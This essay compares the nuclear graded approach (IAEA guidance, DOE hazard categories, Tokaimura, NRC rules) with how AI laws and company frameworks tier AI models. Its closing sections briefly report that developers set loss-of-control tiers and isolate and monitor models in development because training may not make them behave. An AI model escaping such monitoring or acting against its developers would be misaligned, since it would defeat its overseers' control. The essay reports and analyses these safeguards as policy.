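# The graded approach: scaling nuclear safety oversight to hazard, and what it offers AI regulation

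## What the graded approach is and how the IAEA applies it

The graded approach is the nuclear safety principle that safety requirements and official oversight should be stricter for facilities that pose more danger. Its main international source is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA safety standards do not bind member states, but most states have based their national nuclear rules on them. Some AI laws and company policies now sort AI systems into tiers on similar reasoning, so the older nuclear practice is an obvious point of comparison.

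Grading addresses the large differences in hazard between reactors that fall under the same law. A large power reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat. If much of the radioactive material in its core escaped, the surrounding district would have to be evacuated. Its fuel also keeps producing heat after shutdown and melts unless it is cooled. A small teaching reactor at a university may run at a few watts, less than a light bulb. It needs no cooling system and may fit in one or two rooms. Nuclear law covers both because both sustain a nuclear chain reaction. If a regulator required the teaching reactor to meet the power plant's standards for staffing, paperwork and engineering, the university would probably have to close it, and inspectors would spend time on a machine that threatens nobody outside the building. Rules written for the teaching reactor would leave the power plant badly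 under-controlled.

The IAEA has developed the graded approach in particular detail for research reactors, which are used for science, training and isotope production rather than generating electricity. These reactors vary so much in power, fuel and use that uniform requirements would fit few of them.

### Risk and hazard

The IAEA (2022) gives three definitions of the graded approach in its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary*. The general one covers any system of control, including a regulatory system, and makes the stringency of controls "commensurate, to the extent practicable, with the likelihood and possible consequences" of a loss of control, and with the associated level of risk. A narrower definition, for safety requirements, refers to the size and likelihood of people's exposure to radiation. The definition for nuclear security leaves out likelihood and says that security measures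 should be proportionate to the potential consequences of a malicious act. This is probably because sabotage and theft depend on human decisions rather than random processes, so analysts can rarely quantify their likelihood, as the IAEA explains in the glossary's entry on risk.

Risk and hazard are different quantities here. A hazard is a potential for harm. Risk also takes in how likely the harm is, and one of the IAEA glossary's definitions writes it as an expected value:

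R = Σ pᵢCᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of accident scenario i and Cᵢ is a measure of its consequences. (The glossary carries a warning that adding up scenarios with very different consequences is controversial. A frequent small leak and a rare catastrophe can come out with the same R.)

The general definition of grading is therefore about risk. *SSR-3*, the IAEA's *Safety of Research Reactors* (2016), sets the requirements for these reactors and refers to hazard instead. Under its Requirement 12, the use of grading "shall be commensurate with the potential hazard of the facility" and must be based on safety analysis and regulatory requirements.

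Suppose a reactor's worst accident would do 1,000 units of harm and has a one in a thousand chance of happening in any year. The risk from that accident is 1 unit a year. If the operator then installs backup cooling and a second shutdown system, and the chance falls to one in a million, the risk falls to 0.001 units a year. The hazard is still 1,000 units, because the core contains the same radioactive material as before.

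Grading by risk, unlike grading by hazard, gives the operator credit for those protections. This seems fair as long as the protections work. But the regulator then applies lighter oversight to the same equipment that justified it, and any mistake in estimating the probability carries over into the grade. A hazard grade does not depend on that estimate, but it keeps an operator who spends heavily on safety in the same class as one who does the minimum.

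The IAEA does not fully separate hazard from risk. *SSR-3* lists factors for deciding whether grading is allowed, including the quality of the containment structure and the reactor's "inherent and additional safety features". These are protections, so a research reactor's "potential hazard" already partly accounts for them. The accompanying guide, *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Safety Requirements* (2023), defines grading in terms of risk but then sorts reactors by potential hazard. In practice, it seems that hazard determines the starting class and the more detailed analysis of failures and safeguards comes afterwards.

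A grade based only on danger to the public would miss the danger to people inside the facility. Most research reactors pose less danger to the public than a power plant does, but *SSR-3* cautions that they may pose greater hazards to operators, researchers and other users, who have easier access to radioactive material.

### Grading is not waiving

Under the 2023 IAEA guide, every safety requirement applies to every type of research reactor, and nobody may waive one. The graded approach changes only how an operator meets a requirement and how much effort it puts into doing so.

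Some requirements do not vary even in that sense. Every operator carries the prime responsibility for safety and must build a strong safety culture. It must also draw up a comprehensive list of the events that could start an accident and of the site's internal and external hazards, such as fires, floods and earthquakes. The grade can affect how deeply the operator analyses each entry, but the list must be comprehensive at every grade because judging a reactor to be low-hazard depends on knowing what could go wrong with it. Access control is also required at every grade, because even a tiny reactor that may hold little that could harm the public in an accident contains nuclear material that somebody might steal.

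A requirement can also apply in full and still call for very little hardware. All research reactors have to deal with the possible loss of their coolant. At a high-power reactor, this may require an emergency system that collects the lost water and pumps it back through the core. At some critical assemblies, which are very low-power reactors for physics experiments, the used fuel can sit safely in air, so the safety analysis may show that no engineered protection is necessary. This differs from an exemption because the operator still has to meet the requirement by proving that no protection is needed, and the regulator can check that proof.

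The rule against waiving requirements has become stricter. In the 2012 edition of the same guide, the IAEA already held that grading gives no relief from a requirement, but it allowed a separate waiving process that could eliminate one. The 2023 edition has no such process, so a research reactor facility cannot drop individual requirements. However, the IAEA's general standard for governments and regulators still lets a regulator exempt particular activities with the lowest radiation risks from some or all regulatory control.

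### Two steps, worked for two reactors

The method in the 2023 IAEA guide has two steps. Step 1 sorts the whole reactor into one of three grades according to how far a radiological hazard could reach:

- **High potential hazard:** a significant hazard could reach beyond the site. Typical signs are high power, a large radioactive inventory or high-pressure experimental devices.
- **Medium potential hazard:** the hazard stays on the site. These reactors run at up to a few megawatts, with a limited inventory or no high-pressure experiments.
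- **Low potential hazard:** the hazard stays inside the reactor hall and the experimental areas connected to it. Power is low, the inventory is small, or the reactor needs no system to remove heat.

This judgement depends on eleven factors. The first is power and the second is the source term, the radioactive material an accident could release. Others include the amount and enrichment of the fuel, how quickly the chain reaction could speed up, the experiments people run, the distance to population centres and how easily staff can rearrange the core. The sorting is qualitative, and the three classes have no numerical boundaries apart from "a few megawatts", whereas US authorities give figures for some of theirs.

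In step 2, the operator takes the safety requirements one at a time and works out the safety significance of the component or activity concerned, which is how much it matters to preventing or limiting harm. This depends mainly on what would happen if it failed. *SSR-3* adds two factors, how often the component has to act and how soon after an accident starts. The reactor's grade and the component's safety significance together determine the depth of analysis, the frequency of tests and maintenance, the level of approval and the amount of oversight. Even at a high-grade reactor, an experienced operator can write the procedure for simple maintenance on a non-radioactive system, and a maintenance supervisor can review it. The procedure for starting the reactor needs more detail and a more thorough review.

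Two invented facilities illustrate this. One is a 20-megawatt research reactor on the edge of a city, with a high-pressure loop for testing fuel. The other is a teaching reactor of a few watts in a university basement. Step 1 puts the first in the high class and the second in the low one.

Both operators must then write a safety analysis report, the documented case that the facility can be built and run safely. The regulator reviews it before the project may move to its next stage. Under *SSR-3* both reports must cover the same topics, including the site, the design, possible accident sequences, the operating organisation and the emergency arrangements. The 20-megawatt reactor's report will go into far more detail on its design and accident sequences, while the university's can be much shorter.

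The larger difference is in the kind of analysis the report contains. The university can use a bounding analysis, a simple calculation showing that even a worst case stays within safe limits. If that case is at least as bad as any possible accident, nobody has to model each accident separately. The IAEA guide's advice on earthquakes is an example. The analyst first assumes that an earthquake releases the reactor's entire radioactive inventory. If even that would not lead to unacceptable consequences for workers, the public or the environment, the reactor needs no further seismic hazard assessment. The analyst does not have to estimate how likely an earthquake is or how well the building would withstand one. This method requires a reliable upper limit on the harm, which exists here because a reactor cannot release more radioactive material than it holds.

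Bounding analysis usually fails at the 20-megawatt reactor. If the operator combines the reactor's worst conditions into a single imaginary accident, the result may well exceed the limit, even though no real accident would. The operator then has to analyse many events individually, using more realistic assumptions that take more work to defend. Bounding analysis therefore works only for facilities with large safety margins. The university can use it to avoid detailed modelling, but has to accept conservative design limits.

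Oversight follows the same lines. Both reactors pass through authorisation for site, design, construction, commissioning, operation and eventual dismantling, although a regulator may combine some of these stages. The 20-megawatt project can expect a deeper review at each stage, more inspections and more hold points, which are moments when work stops until the regulator has checked it. The teaching reactor may have fewer of both. For several other requirements, the guide's examples suggest the following contrast:

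| Subject | The same for both | 20-megawatt reactor | Teaching reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The reactor can always shut down, and no single failure can prevent it | More redundant shutdown channels | Fewer redundant channels |
| Cooling | Adequate cooling of the core | Pumped cooling, possibly with emergency power | Natural circulation, or no heat removal system |
| Confinement | Control of radioactive releases | Possibly a pressure-retaining containment | A building with suitable ventilation |
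| Safety committee | Independence from the reactor manager | Frequent meetings, mostly in-house experts | Fewer meetings, some outside members |
| Training | The same theoretical content | Up to a few weeks of continuing training a year | Perhaps a few days a year |

The IAEA guide recommends that operators consider the technology's complexity, its maturity and operating experience with it, as well as the reactor's size. A reactor that uses a fuel type with an established record may need much less analysis and testing than one with a new type, which has to go through a qualification process. For unproven designs, *SSR-3* calls for supporting research, performance tests or evidence from comparable uses, followed by monitoring in service. A small reactor with a novel design can therefore receive more scrutiny than its power alone would suggest.

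The result can also change over time. Research reactors change constantly as scientists install new experiments, and each change gets its own classification, from "no effect on safety" to "major effect on safety". A familiar irradiation experiment that needs no cooling may proceed once the operator confirms that it stays within the existing safety analysis. If a new high-hazard device could fail in a way that the safety analysis report does not cover, the operator must revise the report, and the regulator must approve any change to the operating limits before the device runs.

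### A method for regulators

This leaves national regulators with much to decide, and they have decided it differently. The IAEA organises peer reviews, called Integrated Regulatory Review Service missions, in which specialists from other countries examine a national regulator. According to the IAEA's *Application of a Graded Approach in Regulating Nuclear Installations* (2021), these missions found that states differ in how they understand and apply grading, and most of the reviews led to recommendations or suggestions about it. The principle was well established by then, but states reported trouble applying it in a systematic, documented way and asked for guidance. The publication gives no count, and a recommendation does not necessarily mean that a reactor was unsafe. It may only mean that a regulator could not show how it had reached its decisions.

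The IAEA replied in 2021 with TECDOC-1980, which offers regulators a common method for six of their functions: writing regulations and guides, authorisation, review and assessment, inspection, enforcement, and communication with the public and other interested parties. Separate guidance covers emergency preparedness. TECDOC-1980 applies to power plants and fuel factories as well as research reactors. It ranks below a safety standard, and the views in it are formally those of its contributors.

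The method has three steps. The regulator first identifies the decision, for instance how much inspection an installation should get. Next it gathers the factors that bear on the decision and ranks them by safety significance. Some are generic, such as the source term, the location and what the document calls the "proven-ness" of the technology. Others are specific to the regulatory function, which for inspection include the installation's age, recent events and the operator's performance. To rank a factor, the regulator considers both the associated risk and whether existing safeguards are adequate, so it gives credit for protections at this step. Finally it combines the factors into a decision, usually through professional judgement in consultation with experts.

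After an incident, the number of inspectors depends on the event's safety significance. One inspector usually follows up an event of low significance, one or two often follow up a moderate one, and a team follows up a serious one. Enforcement depends on different factors. An operator who finds and reports a violation may be treated more leniently, while a deliberate or repeated violation calls for a harsher response. A good record can justify smaller inspection samples, but under the 2023 IAEA guide it does not reduce the penalty once a violation has occurred.

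The IAEA document describes the outcome as a risk-informed decision. In risk-informed regulation, regulators use estimates of accident likelihood and consequence, along with other evidence, to decide where to be strict. This evidence includes deterministic analysis, in which engineers assume that a given accident happens, however unlikely, and calculate whether the plant would remain safe. Regulators also consider operating experience and legal duties, so the risk estimates alone do not determine the decision.

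The method only partly prevents inconsistency. Regulators who follow it set their ranking criteria in advance, record their reasons and monitor the results, which should make a grade easier to audit and correct. But the method prescribes no single way of ranking the factors, because practice differs from state to state. Where experts disagree, the final decision "will always rely on expert judgement". Two competent regulators could therefore follow all three steps, keep excellent records and still treat the same reactor differently.

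## How US authorities set grades, and where grading has failed

US authorities reduce the role of judgement by attaching numbers to several of their grades. Numbers make a grade quick to assign and easy to check, but changing a single assumption in the calculation can move a facility into a different grade even if the building and its contents stay the same.

The Department of Energy (DOE) is the best-documented example. It owns the country's nuclear weapons plants and national laboratories, hires contractors to run them and regulates their nuclear safety itself. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that Congress created in 1988, reviews the defence facilities and makes recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who may reject them.

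### Hazard categories and threshold quantities

DOE's nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR Part 830, requires contractors to put each nuclear facility in a hazard category. The category depends on how far the significant consequences of an accident could reach:

- **Category 1:** beyond the site.
- **Category 2:** across the site, but not outside it.
- **Category 3:** only the immediate area.
- **Below category 3:** the consequences would be smaller still.

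The first three resemble the IAEA's high, medium and low classes. The last is closer to an exemption, because the rule's requirements for safety analysis and the controls based on that analysis do not apply to it. Under the IAEA guide, by contrast, nobody may waive a safety requirement for a research reactor. At the Hanford site in Washington State, a recent review moved a waste-processing plant and a neighbouring facility below category 3. The contractor is now removing both from the site's nuclear safety documents, according to a report to Congress by the Department of Energy (2026).

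Contractors usually start by comparing a facility's inventory with DOE's published list of threshold quantities, the amounts of each radioactive substance at which a facility moves into a higher category. This takes little calculation. In a second step, they consider the material's form and location, how easily it could disperse, and what energy sources could spread it. They may then adjust the thresholds. Facilities that fall below category 3 at the first step skip the second, so contractors can miss unusual conditions that would release more material than DOE assumed for its list.

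The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Review of DOE Nuclear Facility Hazard Categorization Standards*, sent to the Secretary of Energy in January 2021, showed how much the list matters. DOE allowed contractors to use three documents: its original 1992 standard, an updated 2018 standard, and a directive from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme.

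Suppose a building holds 100 curies of plutonium-239, about 1.6 kilograms. Unless the contractor rules out criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction, the building belongs in category 2 regardless of the threshold. If criticality is ruled out, the 2018 standard still puts the building in category 2, because it sets the boundary between categories 2 and 3 at 67.6 curies. The NNSA directive sets that boundary at 162 curies, which puts the same building in category 3.

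The gap comes from an assumption about lungs. In simplified form, a threshold quantity is

T = D / (f × k)

where D is the dose chosen to mark the boundary, f is the fraction of the material that a person would inhale after an accident, and k is the dose from each curie inhaled. The value of k depends on the material's chemical form, since the body absorbs some compounds from the lungs faster than others. Specialists group these compounds into lung absorption classes. DOE's 1992 and 2018 standards use whichever class gives the highest dose. The NNSA directive used a default class from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which recommends it for cases where "no specific information is available". For plutonium-239 this makes k about 2.4 times smaller, and T therefore 2.4 times larger.

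The Board objected that DOE does have specific information, because it knows what its facilities contain. Several hold uranium dioxide, for which the default class understates the dose. The directive let contractors adjust thresholds for the fraction of material released but included no instruction to check the material's chemical form. For the four substances the Board compared, a category 3 facility could hold two to three times as much material under the directive as under the 2018 standard.

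The lower category also requires less safety analysis. Part 830 lets contractors prepare parts of a category 3 facility's safety analysis, including the hazard analysis, in a "simplified fashion". These facilities do not normally need a separate accident analysis, because they hold too little radioactive material to approach DOE's guideline of a 25 rem radiation dose to the most exposed person off site. This is reasonable for a building that belongs in category 3, but if a building is wrongly placed there, the contractor may miss a hazard or underestimate the importance of the equipment that controls it.

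The Board found a second problem at the bottom of the scale. To set its category 3 thresholds in 1992, DOE took figures from the Environmental Protection Agency and multiplied them by 20. Each figure was based on the stricter of two limits, one on the dose to the whole body and one on the dose to any single organ. The text of the 1992 standard mentioned only the whole-body limit. When DOE and the NNSA later recalculated the thresholds, they followed the text and left out the organ limit, even though the limit on the dose to bone is the stricter one for plutonium. Thresholds for many substances rose as a result, apparently without anyone deciding that category 3 facilities should be allowed to hold more.

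### Using the category for everything

Part 830 does not make the hazard category the only basis for grading. It requires analysis, documentation and action to be commensurate with seven factors:

1. how important the work or equipment is to safety, safeguards and security
2. how large any hazard is
3. the facility's stage of life
4. its mission
5. its particular characteristics
6. how radiological hazards compare in importance with other hazards
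7. any other relevant factor

In 2019 DOE issued a separate standard for writing the safety analyses of category 3 facilities. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Staff Review of DOE Standard 1228-2019* (February 2021) objected that the standard used a facility's category alone to decide how rigorous its analysis should be. The category is based on the radioactive inventory, so it does not account for a tank of toxic chemicals in the same building, which might endanger people off site.

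A building's hazard category can also be a poor guide to the danger facing an individual worker. The Board's staff described people handling material in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves. If another team starts radioactive work in the next room, the building's inventory may rise enough to move the building from category 3 to category 2, even though the first team's hazards may hardly have changed. The staff argued that the analysis protecting those workers should be equally rigorous in either category, because it depends on their task and on how important the glovebox is to their safety.

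The 2019 standard was less demanding in three ways. Analysts had to identify the assumptions behind an accident scenario, but not evaluate whether the facility needed controls to keep those assumptions true. They could assess existing safety equipment qualitatively, using engineering judgement. They could also leave some chemicals out of the hazard evaluation if a separate chemical protection programme managed them adequately.

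DOE staff replied that the first two reductions were intentional and consistent with grading because the radiological hazard was lower. They pointed out that the standard still required a systematic evaluation of hazards and suitable controls, and they expected analysts to arrive at the same controls as under the fuller standard. They considered the standard's treatment of chemicals consistent with other DOE guidance but acknowledged that opinions within the department differed.

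This reply answers only part of the objection. A lower radiological hazard justifies less analysis of radiological hazards, but not of chemical ones. It is also hard to be confident that a simpler analysis will lead to the same controls unless someone does the fuller analysis for at least some facilities. But the Board argued from the wording of the standards and identified no accident or missing control that the standards had caused.

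### What DOE has changed

In May 2021 the NNSA amended its directive to allow the default lung class only where the form of the material justifies it. The Department of Energy (2023) saw no sign that the default thresholds had put any facility in too low a category, or that they could. The plutonium example suggests that they could, at least under the directive's original wording. DOE may be right that they had not, but it had yet to carry out its planned evaluation of how existing defence facilities had used the older methods.

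DOE nevertheless agreed to write one updated standard and incorporate it into Part 830. Another reason for its lawyers was that the rule had referred to the 1992 standard since 2001 without the approval that federal law requires for incorporating an outside document. Existing facilities would keep their categories unless their material changed significantly or they met other criteria that DOE had yet to define.

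The new standard has not appeared. In its 2026 report to Congress, DOE said it had completed, before fiscal year 2025, 11 of the 17 steps in its plan, that three others were late, and that revisions to its standards were "on pause to address Executive Orders". The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *DOE Standards of Interest to the DNFSB* (2026), a list updated in February, gives 2019 as the latest date for both the hazard categorisation standard and the category 3 standard. DOE did issue a new standard on chemical safety programmes in December 2024.

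The Board may also be less able to press the point. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaign appeal on the activist site nuclear-news, says that only one of the Board's five seats is filled, so it cannot issue formal recommendations. It also says that DOE has restricted the Board's access to weapons facilities. DOE's report describes a working relationship in fiscal year 2025, with 12 meetings or briefings and over 3,000 documents supplied.

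### Tokaimura

The plutonium example assumed that the contractor had ruled out criticality. Japan's regulator wrongly accepted that conclusion for a fuel plant in Tokaimura, which had a criticality accident in 1999.

JCO, the company that ran the plant, mostly processed uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. On 30 September its workers were preparing a small order of uranium enriched to 18.8 per cent for an experimental reactor. They poured batch after batch into a tank whose shape made a chain reaction possible, until the tank held over 16 kilograms of uranium oxide. A chain reaction started and continued for about 20 hours.

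The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Review of the Tokai-mura Criticality Accident* (2000) traced much of what went wrong at the plant to its licensing. Japanese officials had found "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence due to malfunction and other failures", a finding that relied heavily on workers following the approved procedures. Because of that finding, the plant was not required to have a criticality alarm, and the national nuclear disaster plan did not cover it. The Japanese regulator had not inspected the plant since 1992. In 1997, after a fire and explosion at another nuclear facility nearby, it reconsidered inspections but decided against them because the operator, JCO, had reported no incidents.

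The accident began at about 10:30 a.m. Responders were at first unsure whether a chain reaction had occurred, and then whether it had stopped. Workers at a nearby lumber yard heard nothing about evacuating until about 3 p.m. Officials eventually evacuated residents within 350 metres and told about 310,000 people to stay indoors. Two of the three operators closest to the tank died of radiation injuries, one in December 1999 and the other in April 2000. Very little radioactive material escaped, and the Japanese government concluded that the release did not affect public health.

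This was a licensing misjudgement, not a formal use of the graded approach. The regulator decided that one hazard did not exist, rather than weighing the plant's hazards and setting controls in proportion to them. Licensing was not the only cause. JCO had written its own faster procedure without approval, laid off about a third of its staff, and had not taught the operators that their actions could start a chain reaction.

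The accident still bears on grading, because a low grade can remove the inspections and alarms that could show it is wrong. An inspector might have noticed the unauthorised procedure, and an alarm would have ended the confusion within seconds. The accident also supports the Board's point about workers, because it killed two people beside the tank while releasing almost nothing to the surrounding area. A grade based only on off-site consequences would have left out most of the harm.

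### The NRC's new rules for reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and fuel plants in the United States. After the Tokaimura accident, it concluded that its oversight already made a similar accident unlikely, and changed nothing in response. Its recent changes come from pressure to license new kinds of reactors faster.

Part 53, which became final in March 2026, sets licensing rules for advanced reactors of any design. The proposed version drew 152 submissions containing 915 separate comments, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Response to Public Comments* (2026). The rule grades components much as the second step of the IAEA method does. "Safety-related" components, which the plant relies on to keep doses within limits in the accidents it must be designed to withstand, face the strictest requirements. A middle class, "non-safety-related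 but safety-significant", covers equipment that matters to overall risk or provides a further layer of defence, and this equipment receives extra attention suited to its function. Everything else can follow ordinary industrial practice. Two identical pumps can therefore face different requirements if only one matters in an accident.

Proposed Part 57 would grade the whole reactor. It would give microreactors, which produce a small fraction of a normal power plant's output, a simpler route to a licence with lighter requirements. To qualify, a design would have to keep the dose from an accident to 1 rem and contain less than 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel material. The Environmental Protection Agency generally advises evacuation or sheltering once the projected dose reaches 1 rem, and the core of a large power reactor holds roughly 100 tons of uranium.

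Anyone with access to the records can check the amount of fuel, but it is only a rough guide to hazard, since the radioactivity in a core depends heavily on how long and how hard the reactor has run. The dose is a better measure of harm, but somebody has to calculate it, and the result depends on which accidents the applicant considers, how much material escapes and which barriers are assumed to work. A design with a calculated dose of 2 rem would fail, but changing one assumption by the factor of 2.4 that separated DOE's two plutonium thresholds would lower the dose to 0.83 rem, and the design would pass.

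An applicant could avoid most of this problem with a bounding analysis showing that the dose would stay under 1 rem even with every barrier gone. The lighter rules would then not depend on equipment that gets little oversight under them. A design that meets the limit only because its fuel coating or containment holds would need enough oversight to show that those barriers work.

Part 57 still appears to be a proposal. In October 2026 the NRC completed a different rule, which lets applicants for commercial licences use test data from reactors that DOE or the Department of War has demonstrated. In *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the agency described it as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025 to speed up reactor licensing. The NRC is also considering a 553-page overhaul of its licensing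 rules, as Patel reported in July in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

### Grading or deregulation

The NRC argues that these changes let it review safe designs faster without lowering its standards. Under the October rule, for instance, applicants must identify any difference in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one, and the NRC still makes its own safety evaluation. The argument for Part 57 is the same as for the university reactor, which would probably close if it had to follow a power plant's rules. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, has given the proposal qualified support. State attorneys general and independent safety experts have objected to it.

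Other critics object to the wider programme. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned in 2025 that the executive order compromised the NRC's independence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued the same year that the rush to power data centres was undermining nuclear regulation.

Both sides can accept the graded approach and still disagree about these rules. Grading gives a less dangerous facility lighter requirements, while deregulation lowers the requirements for a facility that is as dangerous as before. The two are easy to confuse when an agency moves a threshold, because each facility is still treated according to its grade. A building with between 67.6 and 162 curies of plutonium-239 faced lighter rules under the NNSA directive than under DOE's 2018 standard, although the requirements for category 3 were the same under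 both.

So it matters who can change a threshold, and how openly. When the Department of Energy (DOE) revised Part 830 in 2020, some commenters feared that the proposed wording would let it change the categorisation method without consulting the public. In the final rule, *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020), DOE said it would make future changes through formal rulemaking. The NRC's proposals go through public comment, so opponents can at least see and challenge the numbers. But an order to license reactors faster gives the agency a reason to settle doubtful cases in the applicant's favour.

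Operators must currently keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which means continuing to reduce them below the legal limits where that is practical. In 2026 the NRC proposed replacing this open-ended duty with graded dose thresholds. The change would make it clearer what operators have to do, but it would give them less reason to reduce doses that are already below the lowest threshold.

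## How AI laws and company policies assign tiers

AI laws and company policies also sort systems by danger, but regulators cannot measure an AI model's hazard the way they can weigh plutonium. Each law or policy therefore uses a proxy for hazard: the system's use, the amount of computation used to train it, the size of its developer, or the capabilities it shows in tests. The laws and policies also differ in which duties increase with the tier, who assigns the tier, and when it is reviewed.

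### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains two separate sets of tiers, one of which depends on how a system is used. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring, and puts uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement in a high-risk class. For some other systems, including chatbots, it requires only that people be told they are dealing with AI, and it places no special duties on most of the rest. The same language model can therefore be high-risk when an employer uses it to screen job applicants but not when a shop uses it to write advertisements.

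Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Legislators wrote the list of high-risk uses, but each supplier works out whether its system is on it. A supplier may also decide that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical task, but it must document its reasons. For most listed uses, suppliers check their own compliance, and they must repeat the check after substantially changing the system. The European Commission reviews the list every year.

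Most of these high-risk duties have not started. They were due in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The amending law also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

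The Act's other set of tiers covers general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many products. A model belongs in the upper tier, "systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides.

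The Commission can also designate a model below this compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes a large reach once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model.

Developers in the systemic-risk tier must test their models, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not delay them, according to the National Law Review. The Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation six months after it is made. The Commission can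 also change the 10²⁵ figure without a new act of parliament.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, assigns tiers by training compute and revenue. A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". If its revenue, including that of its affiliates, also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

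New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two thresholds. The original bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Amendments signed in March 2026 adopted California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules under the Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes, so duties could grow without another vote in the legislature.

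In both states, developers determine their own tier. This leaves little room for argument, since computation and revenue can both be counted, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment and almost no sales could train a model as capable as any other and stay out of the upper tier. Under both laws, grading individual models by capability is left to the framework that each large developer must write.

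Three federal proposals, none of which is law, would take some of this judgement away from developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

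### Company frameworks

The leading developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

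OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the EU. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. Its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory. In biology, a model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches Tier 3 if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without a human.

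These tiers describe hazard, because they concern what a model could do or help somebody do. OpenAI bases its decision to release a model on risk, meaning the scale and probability of the harm that remains after safeguards. It treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and prompting may later get more out of it. It has also placed models above a threshold because it could not rule out that they had crossed it. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models, and reviews the whole framework at least once a year.

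The same company sets the thresholds, applies them and can rewrite them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, in August 2026. The announcement came after the company concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI did apply the existing threshold, although the timing could look like moving it just as a model reached it. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first Critical model.

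OpenAI also grades by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. Before each new stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. Staff use gives the model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI first tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. Before public release, OpenAI adds further tests, with outsiders testing the most capable models, and after release it investigates suspicious users. A model can therefore face new checks when its access grows, even if its abilities stay the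 same.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic described its AI Safety Levels as "modeled loosely after the US government's biosafety level (BSL) standards". Those standards sort laboratory work with microbes into four levels, with stricter containment at each higher level, and have no direct connection with the nuclear graded approach. Anthropic put models with no meaningful catastrophic risk at level 1 and its own models of the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomy.

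Anthropic later made the levels less central to its policy. In 2024 it redefined them as sets of safeguards and wrote separate capability thresholds to decide which set a model needed. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, relies more on regular risk reports, in which Anthropic argues from evidence how much danger its models pose and how well its safeguards work. That version also separates what Anthropic would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and weakens its earlier commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The change replaces a simple set of levels with something closer to a case-by-case safety analysis, which can take in more evidence but will make it harder for outsiders to tell when Anthropic has broken a promise.

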